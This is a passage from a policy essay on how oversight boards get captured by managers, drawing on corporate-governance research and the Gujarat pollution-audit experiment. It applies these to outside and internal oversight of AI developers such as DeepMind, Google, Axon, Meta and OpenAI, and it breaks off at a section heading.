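A board whose findings carry force still can't check managers if its members stop making findings. A monitor is captured when it comes to serve the people it should be watching. A captured board can keep every right in its founding contract, meet on schedule and publish a report each year while its members quietly drop the questions that managers find hardest to answer. Outsiders will struggle to distinguish such a board from one that investigated thoroughly and found nothing.

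### Six routes to capture

The simplest way for managers to capture a monitoring board is to choose its members. A chief executive who picks his own monitors can look for people who already agree with him or who dislike confrontation, so he hardly needs to influence them afterwards. If sitting members choose their successors, as the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust do, managers have less say, but the board tends to keep its first members' outlook.

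Pay can also capture monitors, though more slowly. A monitor who is paid by the company and whose contract is about to expire has a reason to be agreeable, even if nobody threatens them. A monitor who doesn't care about renewal may still hope for later work, which is a particular problem in AI because the people best able to judge a safety test are also the people AI companies want to hire.

Friendship between monitors and managers is harder to spot. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) cites Hwang and Kim (2009), who suggest that chief executives favour appointees with similar views or social ties. A monitor who owes the chief executive an early promotion may be scrupulous about money but still give him the benefit of every doubt. In the Blue Bell case, Delaware's Supreme Court doubted that a director could be impartial about the family that had made his career.

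The remaining two routes, dependence on managers' information and gradual adoption of their outlook, involve no disloyalty. A monitor who relies on managers for information mostly learns about problems they have noticed and chosen to mention, and he has to stay on good terms with them to keep receiving it. Anyone who spends years in a company's meetings also starts to find its habits normal. This is especially likely for embedded evaluators, who share an office with the people they assess, and for overseers who also help to run the business. At OpenAI, for example, largely the same people sit on the boards of the nonprofit and of the company it controls.

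### What a board seat can buy

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, the economist Tirole (1985) argued that coalitions between supervisors and the people they supervise can considerably reduce both supervisory effort and communication within the hierarchy. His 1986 article on the subject describes an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of what the worker has done. He can't forge proof, but he can hide it, and the worker may reward him for that. The owner can therefore rely on the supervisor only if the supervisor gains more from reporting than the worker can offer him for silence.

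Suppose a member of a monitoring board finds an email proving that the chief executive lied to the directors. The chief executive hints that a seat on the company's board of directors may soon open. The seat would be worth $900,000 to the monitor. He thinks he has a one in three chance of getting it if he keeps quiet and none if he reports the email, so silence is worth $300,000 to him.

Reporting the email would improve his reputation, and he values that improvement at $50,000. If he hides the email, there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will find out and he will lose $1 million in future work and standing, so reporting also spares him an expected loss of $100,000. The total value of reporting is $150,000, which is not enough to persuade him, so he keeps quiet.

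The table shows what happens if the company changes the terms.

| Change | Value of silence | Value of reporting | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300,000 | $150,000 | Keeps quiet |
| A second reviewer raises the chance of discovery to 30% | $300,000 | $350,000 | Reports |
| A ban on later work for the company cuts his chance of the seat to one in ten | $90,000 | $150,000 | Reports |
| Better pay raises what he would lose on discovery to $1.5 million | $300,000 | $200,000 | Keeps quiet |
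| Better pay and a second reviewer together | $300,000 | $500,000 | Reports |

Paying monitors well does little to prevent bribery unless someone also checks their work, because a monitor who expects never to be caught can take a bribe and keep the salary.

The example leaves out conscience, and many people would report the email whatever they stood to gain by keeping quiet. But a board that is supposed to work for decades shouldn't depend on having such people in every seat. A monitor who has watched two of his predecessors become directors can also infer, without anyone making an offer, that keeping quiet might earn him the same job.

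A board seat is also an unusually cheap bribe for a chief executive to offer, because the company pays its directors. A worker bribing a monitor with his own money won't spend more than the silence is worth to him. But the chief executive has few seats to give away. If any one of five monitors can report alone, he must satisfy everyone who has seen the evidence, whereas if a report needs three votes, he can block it by keeping three members quiet. Japan's rule that each statutory auditor can investigate alone, even if the others object, therefore makes the auditors harder to capture as well as more active.

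### How success weakens a board

Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, ask why many boards monitor chief executives effectively even though chief executives influence who sits on them. They propose that the chief executive and the sitting directors negotiate, often tacitly, over who will fill each vacancy. The chief executive's bargaining power depends on how able he or she seems compared with possible replacements.

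A new chief executive has little bargaining power. Nobody knows yet how good he is, so the directors could replace him without losing much, and they fill the next board vacancy with someone who will monitor him. If the company then has two excellent years, the directors will think a successor would probably be worse, and he can ask for something in return for staying. He may take part of it as pay, but he also prefers less monitoring, so he asks for a less independent director, who in the model dislikes monitoring more. At the next vacancy, he bargains with a board that already includes one director he wanted.

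If the chief executive instead performs badly, a board that is still independent looks more closely and may dismiss him. His successor then starts again from a weak position. *CEO Power and Board Dynamics* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) explains that talented chief executives may therefore end up at firms with less independent boards, and that a board's independence may fall the longer one person is in charge.

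This is not obviously a bad bargain for shareholders. The directors are relaxing their watch over a chief executive who has done well, and losing him may be worse than having a friendly director. The argument does not hold for a body that monitors conduct. Two years of excellent revenue show that a chief executive can sell AI models, but they are poor evidence that he tells the directors the truth about them. At OpenAI in 2023, almost the whole staff threatened to leave, which gave Sam Altman a very strong bargaining position regardless of whether he had been candid.

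Some evidence supports this pattern, but less strongly than the story implies. *CEO-Board Dynamics* followed companies from 1920 to 2011 and found that board independence rises when a new chief executive arrives, falls during their tenure, and falls further after good performance. The effect of tenure was economically small. Chief executives also became more likely to chair the board the longer they served, so a successful one may gain power in ways that a count of independent directors misses.

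If outsiders appoint a monitoring board, the chief executive cannot bargain over vacancies, but can still bargain over anything else that comes up for renewal, such as the board's contract, budget or access to a new computer system. A developer that has just released a very successful model is in a good position to ask for easier terms, and may be the one that most needs watching. While the company still needs to prove itself, the board's founders should fix these terms for as long a period as they can.

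### Directors who arrived after the chief executive

Coles, Daniel and Naveen tested whether directors who join under a chief executive monitor him less. They call such directors "co-opted", and define co-option as

co-option = directors appointed after the chief executive took office ÷ all directors

Co-option is the share of a board's directors who joined after the chief executive, so a board of ten with four such directors has a co-option of 0.4. Across large, medium and small US companies in the S&P indices from 1996 to 2010, the average was 0.47, meaning that nearly half of a typical board had joined after the person it was overseeing.

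Coles and colleagues found that an increase in co-option of one standard deviation (a common measure of the spread in data) weakened the link between poor performance and a chief executive's dismissal by about two thirds. For example, if a bad year raises the chance of dismissal by 3 percentage points at a company with an average board, it would raise it by only about 1 point at an otherwise similar company whose board is one standard deviation more co-opted. Chief executives with co-opted boards were also paid more, without a closer link between pay and performance, and their companies invested more in physical assets.

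The usual measure of independence, which is mainly whether a director has other ties to the company, explained little of this. Independent directors who had joined after the chief executive behaved much like the other co-opted directors. Those who had joined before him were associated with closer monitoring, although they made up only about 35 per cent of the average board. This is a little surprising, because many of them had hired him and one might have expected them to defend their choice.

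Co-option might simply reflect how long a chief executive has served, and he may have lasted because he is good. Coles and colleagues therefore removed the part of co-option that his length of service could explain, and found similar results. They also used a rule change in 2002, when the US stock exchanges began to require that a majority of directors be independent. Companies that fell short appointed new independent directors, all of whom by definition arrived after the chief executive. The rule raised co-option at these companies for reasons unrelated to their performance, and comparing them with companies that already complied gave broadly the same results.

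So a reform meant to make boards more independent of the chief executive filled some of them with directors who had joined after he took office. The number of co-opted directors at US companies has kept rising since, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (2025).

The study measures dismissal only roughly, since it counts every departure before the age of 60 as forced. Like the research on two-tier boards, it also tests how directors respond to poor results, not to dishonesty. Comparing directors' start dates with the chief executive's is little help at a company whose founder has always run it, because nearly every director will have joined after him, even one appointed by his harshest critics. At such a company an outsider has to find out who chose each monitor, which takes more work.

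### Auditors in Gujarat

Better evidence on what slows capture comes from pollution audits of factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Under the original rules, each plant chose the firm and paid it directly. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator to test what would happen if plants neither chose nor directly paid their auditors (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

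The old system already had safeguards, but they had not worked well. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm for inaccurate reports. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, clearly less than it cost to take and analyse all the required samples, so some auditors were presumably not taking them.

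The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers picked about half of them at random and changed four things for them:

- they assigned each plant an auditor at random
- they paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to do the work properly
- they sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning
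- in the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings had been closer to the repeat readings

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end, the researchers secretly re-checked a sample of these auditors' readings too. For particulate matter from boilers, the auditors reported 93 per cent of readings as within the legal limit, but the researchers found that 59 per cent were above it. The auditors had placed nearly three quarters of their readings just under the limit, where they would look legal without looking too good. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal.

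Under the new system, false reports of this kind fell by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported more pollution at plants where the new rules applied than at plants that had hired them directly. This is the most useful result for anyone designing a monitoring board, because it shows that the same firms were more honest under better terms, and that the improvement did not come simply from finding more honest auditors.

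The plants then polluted less. Six months after the last audits, average emissions at the treated plants were 0.21 standard deviations lower. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the extreme readings. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, whom the regulator punishes most severely. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of roughly a tenth of the plants that submitted audits. An AI developer's monitoring board has no such threat to back it, so honest reports might change managers' behaviour much less.

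Because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, they cannot say how much each one contributed. But they saw reported pollution jump at the treated plants when the payments for accuracy began, which suggests that those payments helped on their own. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. For instance, with central payment but no random assignment, a plant could still shop for a lenient auditor.

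The experiment also bears on whether monitors gradually adopt a client's outlook. Bazerman and other psychologists had suggested that auditors who are deeply involved in their clients' interests find it impossible to stay impartial. If that had been the main problem in Gujarat, changing the auditors' pay and assignment should have done little. But these auditors spent only about one day at a plant in each of three seasons, so they had little time to absorb its outlook. An evaluator who works inside an AI company for three years has much more.

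Gujarat kept the reform. Since 2015 the regulator has used software to assign auditors to plants at random across the state, so neither auditors nor plants have a say in the match, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The experimenters belong to J-PAL's research network.

### Matching remedies to routes

A remedy for one kind of capture may not help with the others, and some remedies make another kind worse. The table lists the main kinds that a monitoring board faces.

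| Remedy | Route it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An outside body appoints the members | Selection by managers | The outside body's own loyalties |
| Each member serves one fixed term | Hopes of renewal | Hopes of a job afterwards |
| Managers cannot remove a member without serious cause | Threats of dismissal | Members who do very little |
| Members may not work for the company for some years afterwards | Hopes of later work | Jobs with its investors and partners |
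| An endowment pays for the board | Control through pay and budgets | Managers' control of access |
| The board has its own staff and lawyers | Dependence on managers' information | Staff who want to join the company |
| Inspectors move on after a few years | Friendship, and adoption of the company's outlook | Dependence on managers while new inspectors learn |
| A second reviewer repeats some of the work | Softened or false findings, whatever caused them | Matters that left no record |

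If members serve only a single term, its length affects how quickly managers can capture the board. If five members serve five years each and one leaves every year, a chief executive who gains influence over appointments can fill a majority of the seats in about three years. With ten-year terms and a vacancy every two years, it takes about six. The research on co-opted directors suggests that members appointed before the chief executive took office are particularly valuable, and long, staggered terms keep some of them in place. Long terms also allow more time for friendships with managers to form, so the staff who deal with managers every week should rotate faster than the members.

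A member serving a single term does not have to worry about renewal, but in her final year she may be tempted to favor a potential employer. Fixed terms should therefore be combined with restrictions on later work. The restrictions should probably come with some pay, or the board will attract only people who are retired or already rich.

An endowment is expensive, but not unreasonably so. A board that spends $5 million a year and draws 4 per cent of its capital annually needs $125 million. Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest at least eight times as much in evaluation capacity. The company would have to give the money irrevocably, since a fund it can take back gives managers the same hold over the board as an annual budget. The fund should also cover legal fees, because a board that must ask the company to pay for a case against the company will not last through months of litigation.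 The monitors of the Anatibant trial spent months unable to act while a sponsor fought in court.

Re-checking is harder to apply to executives than to factories, because a chief executive's candour can't be measured again the way a second engineer can re-measure a chimney ten days later. A board could instead select one in five of its closed inquiries at random and give the same evidence to a second reviewer who does not know the original conclusion. If the second reviewer keeps finding problems where the first found none, the first is either careless or captured. The selection must be random, because an inspector who knows which files will be reviewed again can be strict with those and lenient with the rest.

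The effect of better pay depends on this kind of check, as the board seat example showed. Duflo and colleagues cite Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), who found that higher wages reduced corruption in hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

Random assignment would be harder to copy because few organisations can assess a frontier AI model, whereas more than thirty audit firms were active in the Gujarat experiment each year. A neutral body could still decide which evaluator goes to which developer. Even if the assignment were not random, evaluators would no longer be rewarded for a reputation for leniency, because developers would not choose them. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which compares audit systems in finance, health, environmental protection and other fields, treats the selection, pay and rotation of auditors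 as parts of one design problem. Every system it surveyed also gave auditors some way to see confidential information. An evaluator assigned by a neutral body would still depend on the developer if the developer could deny access to its systems.

### Safety teams as independent agencies

Most of these remedies protect people outside the company. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) proposes giving similar protection to safety teams inside it, modeled on independent US government agencies such as the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only for cause. Its money comes from interest on securities it owns, so Congress cannot cut off its funding. These protections leave a president who wants to stimulate the economy before an election with few ways to make the Federal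 Reserve agree.

Caputo applied this to two groups at OpenAI. The Preparedness Team tests models for dangerous capabilities and reports to the Safety Advisory Group, which decides whether to take a case to the company's leaders and the board. At the time, the chief executive appointed the advisory group's members and chair after consulting the board. Membership rotated every year, and OpenAI's framework protected no one in either group from dismissal. The directors, who could overrule the chief executive, therefore learned about risks through people whose positions depended on him. If the team saw a danger and the advisory group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing.

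He suggested that the board should have to ratify appointments, that members should be protected against removal, and that the work should be paid for from a separate fund that doesn't depend on the company's growth. These changes address selection, fear of dismissal and pay. They do much less about friendship or a shared outlook, since the safety team would still eat lunch with the people whose models it tests, and many of its members would own shares in the company. A team with this protection would be a much better source of information for a monitoring board, but it still couldn't adequately replace one.

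Caputo criticises the yearly rotation because it gives the advisory group little chance to build up institutional memory. Frequent rotation makes friendships with managers less of a problem, but it also leaves inexperienced members facing managers who remember the earlier arguments. Where managers control the appointments, it also lets them choose new members every year.

Two years on, the Safety Advisory Group still recommends and the chief executive or his designee still decides. Developers have moved closer to Caputo's idea in one respect with the White House accord of September 2026, which promises an internal team that checks safety controls and a board committee that receives its reports. But a reporting line to the directors protects the person reporting less than a rule about who can dismiss them. A rule allowing removal only for cause might not have saved the three safety researchers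 whom OpenAI dismissed that October, since breaking its rules on sensitive information could well be cause, but it would have required someone to establish whether they had broken those rules.

Caputo acknowledges that safety teams that managers can't control will slow decisions and use money that could have gone into useful products. The Supreme Court, he notes, has been moving against independent agencies on much the same grounds. He replies that the comparison with government is imperfect, because a president is at least supposed to serve the whole public, while an AI company's profits can conflict with the public good. He also thinks that labs would still need outside regulation, and that OpenAI's experience in 2023 shows that institutions alone may not be enough.

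### What protection costs

A well-protected monitor can be out of touch. Someone appointed in 2020 to a single ten-year term would have started before ChatGPT existed and still have four years left. Managers may also respond to a monitor they can't influence by telling it only what the contract requires, as the theory of friendly boards predicts. Rights to records help, and so does a staff of specialists who serve shorter terms than the board's members.

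Closer monitoring may also discourage worthwhile risks. *The bright side of co-opted boards*, a study of patents and their citations, suggests that co-opted directors promote innovation because they shield managers' careers when a risky project fails. That is a good reason not to fill a board of directors with outsiders who punish every failure. It applies less to a monitoring board that leaves business judgement alone and checks only whether executives told the directors about the risks. Such a board would have no reason to penalise an executive for a failed experiment if he had told the directors it was risky.

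Protection from removal is harder to defend when a monitor is lazy, careless with secrets or hostile. Someone other than the managers has to be able to remove such a person. Italy requires a court's approval to remove a statutory auditor, and a developer could imitate this by giving a panel of retired judges the same role by contract. The contract should define cause for removal to include leaking a model's security details or missing half the meetings, but not publishing a finding that the company dislikes. The board should also have to publish how many inquiries it opened and how long each one took, so that outsiders can see if it has stopped working.

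Outsiders can also capture monitors. Whoever appoints the members or endows the fund gains some of the influence that managers have lost. A government might want the monitor to overlook a military project. A donor who believes that AI development should stop has a reason to prefer monitors who find fault. A monitor who hopes to work for a rival developer also has a reason to find fault, so restrictions on later work should cover competitors as well as the company. Dividing the appointments among several outside bodies makes it harder for any one to take control, but members who owe their seats to different bodies may have trouble agreeing on a report.

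## Review and advisory bodies that technology companies created earlier

Several technology companies voluntarily appointed outsiders to monitor them before anyone proposed embedding evaluators at AI developers. The best known are a panel that reviewed DeepMind's health business, an AI council at Google, an ethics board at Axon, and Meta's Oversight Board. The first three could not make company decisions, so they are about as close as the industry has come to trying out a monitoring board.

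### DeepMind Health's independent reviewers

DeepMind, an AI company that Google bought in 2014, launched a health unit in February 2016. The unit's first product was Streams, a phone app that alerts hospital staff when a blood test suggests acute kidney injury. When DeepMind launched the unit, it also announced a panel of nine independent reviewers. They could look into anything the unit did, and their only obligation was to publish a report every year.

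Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, chose the members of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel. None had worked with him, and many had never met him, according to the panel's first report (2017). The members were unpaid. DeepMind Health gave them £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts, and when they spent £59,315 in the first year, it covered the difference. They signed a short pledge instead of a non-disclosure agreement, so they could talk to journalists whenever they liked. Julian Huppert, the former member of parliament who chaired the panel, recalls that they could see everything except confidential patient data (Huppert, in *A New model for oversight of technology companies*).

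The reviewers knew they could not judge the security of the software themselves. They asked three companies for quotes and hired one, First Base Technologies, which spent two weeks examining the app, the servers, the data centre and the way DeepMind wrote its code. It found 11 weaknesses, ten of low and one of medium severity, and the reviewers published the results. Huppert asked Microsoft's health business if it would consider a similar audit. The business replied that it didn't need one because it knew its software was secure.

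In October and November 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, sent DeepMind five years of identifiable records on 1.6 million patients so that DeepMind could test Streams. The panel's hardest question was whether DeepMind had broken data protection law or breached patients' confidence, and it asked a lawyer at Mills & Reeve for his opinion. He found no evidence of a breach of confidence and concluded that DeepMind had only processed the data on the hospital's behalf. Legal responsibility for using the records in a test therefore lay with the Royal Free. The panel criticised the original agreement, which DeepMind and the hospital had already replaced, as unclear, and declined to comment on the hospital's role.

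That same week, the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the law. One reason, according to Wired-Gov's *Royal Free* (2017), was that it had not adequately told patients about the test. The Commissioner also treated DeepMind as a processor, which was consistent with the panel's legal advice.

But the panel had asked only whether DeepMind was legally responsible for the transfer, not whether its managers should have accepted 1.6 million people's records to test an app. The privacy campaign group medConfidential objected that safe ways to test such software already existed and that DeepMind had used none of them. Its *Initial comment on the Google DeepMind Independent Reviewers' report* compared the report to an alibi from DeepMind's mother. After the ruling, DeepMind criticized itself more harshly than its reviewers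 had, saying that it had underestimated the complexity of the rules on patient data and had thought too little about patients and the public.

The reviewers had also never asked DeepMind the obvious question of how its aims for the Royal Free's data had changed. The panel admitted this at the press briefing, after journalists asked whether DeepMind had originally meant to use AI on the data and Huppert offered his interpretation. Another reviewer said that Streams used a "different kind" of AI, and DeepMind had to explain afterwards that it used none (Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data*). None of the nine reviewers was an expert in data protection. At Wirecard, KPMG had asked for the right documents and could not get them, whereas DeepMind's reviewers could probably have had any document they wanted but did not ask about the company's change of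 aims.

DeepMind responded to the panel's criticism. It began to fix the security weaknesses, published its new contracts with hospitals, and expanded its work with patients, which the reviewers called the most radical change since their first report. It also agreed to pay each reviewer £6,157 a year. In return, it asked for at least five working days' notice before the panel published anything outside the annual report. A DeepMind executive kept the final say over new reviewers.

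In its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) asked whether Alphabet, Google's parent company, could order the health unit to break its promises, and how much a new chief executive could change. The panel recommended that the unit entrench its separation from Alphabet.

The report came out in June 2018. On 13 November, DeepMind announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) that the Streams team would join Google. In the announcement, DeepMind promised that hospitals would keep control of their patients' data but did not mention the panel. Research Professional News reported that the move would end the panel. According to Huppert, neither of the two groups that took over the unit's work has used anything like the panel since.

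Accounts of the panel's access differ. Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that members had questioned their access to information, the weight of their recommendations and DeepMind's independence from Google. Huppert is much more positive, but he describes one important limit. The reviewers were free to publish everything and had signed no confidentiality agreement, so DeepMind could not tell them about Alphabet-level matters. These presumably included any plan to move the unit, the kind of decision that ended the panel's work.

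A monitoring board could avoid this by agreeing to keep a short list of subjects confidential, such as pending reorganisations, while keeping the right to say publicly that it is withholding information. Its founding contract should also bind whoever takes over the business. Otherwise managers can get rid of the board by moving the work it monitors to another part of the group.

### Google's external advisory council

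Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer, said the council would review the company's AI projects and plans (MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy*, 2019). Google invited eight people to advise it on subjects such as facial recognition and algorithmic bias (Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*).

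Within a week, one of the eight people named to Google's AI ethics council had declined to join. Nearly 2,500 employees signed a petition to remove another, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, partly because of comments she had made about trans people. The council was supposed to meet four times a year, according to The Week's *Why Google has dropped its AI ethics board*, but Google closed it on 4 April, nine days after the launch. Google said in an update to its original announcement, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), that the council "can't function as we wanted" and that it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

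The council collapsed before it had time to find anything, so its budget and access hardly mattered. The main lesson is about how members are chosen. Employees objected to a member whom their managers had picked. A quarrel like that would seriously weaken a monitoring board, because the board depends on employees for evidence and people who distrust a member's motives will be slow to tell her what they saw.

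Employees who can drive out a member over her opinions could also drive out one whose questions threaten a profitable release. OpenAI's staff had similar power over its directors in 2023. A company could reduce this risk by asking employees for objections before it appoints anyone, and afterwards allowing removal only for serious cause.

### Axon's AI ethics board

Axon, the maker of Tasers, had a 12-member AI ethics board whose advice on the company's technology was not binding. Barry Friedman, the board's former chair, told The Markup that the board's operating principles required Axon to consult the board before announcing plans like the one for Taser-armed drones, which the company made public in June 2022 (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023).

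The arrangement worked reasonably well for a time. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) says that members saw their influence in some of Axon's decisions, though the company occasionally rejected their advice. In spring 2022 the members considered a narrow pilot study of drones armed with Tasers and, according to AI News, voted 8–4 to recommend against it.

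A few weeks later Axon announced a far larger plan to develop Taser drones, place them in schools and other possible targets of mass shootings, and surround those places with cameras that streamed in real time. Friedman said that he had "begged" the chief executive, Rick Smith, not to go public without consulting the board. On 6 June nine of the 12 members resigned. They said in a press release, *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022), that Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them. They also argued that there were "far less harmful alternatives" for preventing shootings (Fortune, 2022).

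Axon then paused development of the drone and said it had meant the announcement to start a conversation (Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022)). But the company remained interested in drones, and by September 2023 it had bought a military drone maker.

Axon went ahead with its plan after its advisory board privately voted against a small pilot, but paused within days of most board members publicly resigning. The resignations may not have been the only reason, since many other people also criticised the plan. They also left far fewer outsiders in a position to ask what "paused" meant or how long the pause would last.

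The members resigned over two complaints, which a monitoring board would treat differently. One was about the product, armed drones in schools, although four of the 12 members had been willing to allow at least a pilot. The other was about conduct, specifically whether Axon's managers had kept their promise to consult the board. A monitoring board could have answered that second question by comparing two dates, and published its finding without resigning or taking a view on the drones.

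### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, launched its Oversight Board in 2019, and the board began work in 2020. Its members include academics, journalists and people from civil society. They hear users' appeals over posts that Meta has removed or left up. Their rulings on those posts bind the company, but their recommendations on its wider policies do not, as Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* explains.

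By the definitions used here, the board has operational control over a very small part of Meta's business. It can order Meta to restore a photograph but not to rewrite the rule under which Meta removed it. Meta gives up little by accepting these orders, since a single post rarely matters to its revenue.

Meta funds the Oversight Board through a separate trust and company, which also handle its administration. According to the board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), its co-chairs have joined the company's managers, so the people who lead the casework now share responsibility for strategy and the budget. None of the other three bodies had its own organisation on this scale.

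The Oversight Board's main dispute with Meta over access to information concerned cross-check, a system that gave posts by prominent users extra review. In 2021 the board said that Meta had not been fully forthcoming about it. The board's power over individual posts was little help, because reviewing a post can show whether Meta applied its rules correctly but not that the company runs a separate process for certain people. To learn that, the board needed either a right to inspect Meta's systems or an honest answer from the company's staff.

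Meta replies in public to every recommendation, which makes this board much easier to assess than the others. But the results depend on who counts and what they count:

| Who counted | Recommendations | Result | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board, annual report for 2024 | 317 | 74% | Meta has carried it out, is working on it, or says it already does it |
| Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) | 326, to the end of 2025 | 80% | Meta has promised to carry it out or to explore whether it can |

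Neither figure shows how often the board changed what Meta does. If Meta says it already does what the board recommends, nothing has changed, and if it promises to explore an idea, it may never act on it. Meta's appendix on the second half of 2025 sorts 89 recommendations by status, with 21 marked as complete, 49 as in progress, 17 as long term and 2 as needing no further updates. These 89 are not the full set, so they don't give the board's overall success rate, but they do show how much of the headline figure may be unfinished work.

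Even an accurate count of completed recommendations would be a poor measure of influence, because the board chooses what to recommend. Suppose it makes ten easy requests and two that would cost Meta a lot of money. If Meta accepts only the ten easy ones, the board can report an 83 per cent success rate despite failing on both difficult requests. A captured board could raise the rate further by making only easy requests. Outsiders would learn more from a list of the refusals, with Meta's reasons.

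Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) says the board has become an "industry-leading model" and helps the company with some of its most complex decisions. In December 2025, the board looked back on five years of work and claimed to have won more transparency and accountability from Meta, but it also admitted to frustrations.

### Three conditions for AI companies

Two members of the Oversight Board have tried to apply its experience to AI. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, set three conditions for effective oversight:

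- **Independence.** The overseers can make decisions that bind the company, and the company must answer their other recommendations in public. They choose their own members, who come from different regions and cultures, and the company cannot punish them by taking back their funding.
- **Outside standards.** The overseers judge the company by rules that it cannot change whenever they become inconvenient. These may be its own earlier commitments or, as at the Oversight Board, international human rights law.
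- **Transparency.** The public can see what the overseers decided, how they decided it and how the company responded.

They add some practical requirements, including irrevocable funding and fixed, staggered terms from which members can be removed only for cause.

Yoshino and Lemos recommend something close to the board they sit on, and a reader should allow for that. They disclose their membership, call the board "far from perfect" and concede that moderating posts differs from governing AI. They also say Meta has adopted roughly 75 per cent of the board's recommendations in whole or in part. That seems to be much the same measure as the board's 74 per cent, which includes work in progress and things Meta says it was already doing, so "adopting" is a generous word.

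Their second condition is the most useful one for a monitoring board. No AI equivalent of human rights law sets how dangerous a model may be before a company must withhold it, so the board would mostly have to use the developer's own safety framework. The developer can rewrite that framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026. The board should therefore judge managers by the version in force on the day they acted, and publish a notice whenever they loosen the framework.

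The first condition requires the power to give orders, which a monitoring board lacks. Yoshino and Lemos argue that governance must work faster than legislation because AI develops so quickly, and an overseer that can give orders is certainly faster than one that has to persuade. But a board with that power would have to defend its own decisions. The public reply is easier to adopt because it doesn't require that power.

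None of the three conditions gives the overseers a right to information about the company. Even transparency, as Yoshino and Lemos define it, means only that the public can see what the overseers do. This gap is surprising after cross-check, though it may matter less for appeals about posts, where the board usually has the post in front of it. A board that wants to know whether an executive lied about a safety test starts with no evidence, and could meet all three conditions without ever finding out.

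### Access, publication and survival

The four bodies differed most in what they could see and say:

| Body | Access | Publication | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Health's reviewers | Almost everything in the unit, but not Alphabet's plans | Free to publish | Ended when the unit moved to Google |
| Google's council | Never tried | Never tried | Closed after nine days |
| Axon's ethics board | A promise of consultation, which members say Axon broke | Members explained their resignation in public | Nine of 12 members resigned |
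| Meta's Oversight Board | Disputed over cross-check | Publishes rulings and recommendations | Still at work |

These bodies' access to information did not depend on their formal power over the company. DeepMind's reviewers could not order the company to do anything, yet they read its unredacted contracts and sent a security firm into its data centre. Meta's board can overrule the company on individual posts, but it complained that the company had not told it enough. This supports the view that a monitor should bargain for rights to information before a vote or a veto. However, the DeepMind panel may have gained access more easily because it reviewed a young unit that badly needed the public's trust and was not yet making much money. Managers of a mature business might have been less open.

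DeepMind's reviewers were free to publish, but this gave them less credibility than they had hoped. Huppert writes that journalists were used to "independent" reports that companies had cleaned up before release, so they sometimes took the panel's mild criticisms as hints of something much worse. He also thinks the panel did not last long enough for people to get used to its work. A new monitoring board should probably expect a few years of similar suspicion, which is another reason to protect it from early closure.

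Only Meta's board has lasted, and an obvious explanation is that it has a trust and a separate company. Another is that Meta finds the board useful, because it takes responsibility for some decisions that would be unpopular either way and has never been able to stop a product. Observers cannot tell these explanations apart until the board does something that Meta badly wants to prevent.

Three of the four bodies closed or lost most of their members, but four cases cannot show how often such bodies fail. If they were a random sample of all oversight bodies at technology companies, the standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true failure rate would run from about 19 to 99 per cent. They are not a random sample, because Google's council and Axon's board, like the auditors at Olympus and Parmalat, are famous for what went wrong. The sample leaves out bodies that succeeded quietly and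 panels that met twice a year and approved everything.

A single case can still refute a general claim. DeepMind gave outsiders broad access without strict secrecy agreements for more than two years, which companies often say cannot be done, and Huppert does not report any leak of its secrets. Axon's case shows that a written duty to consult is not enough to make managers consult. To estimate rates, a researcher would need a list of every review or advisory body that technology companies have created, including those that closed without a press release.

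## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

DeepMind could end its health panel by moving the health team to Google. OpenAI would find it much harder to get rid of its Safety and Security Committee, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee a condition of letting the company restructure. The committee can also block the release of a model, which gives it more power than a monitoring board. Its record is some evidence of whether that power helps overseers find out what managers are doing.

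### How the committee got its powers

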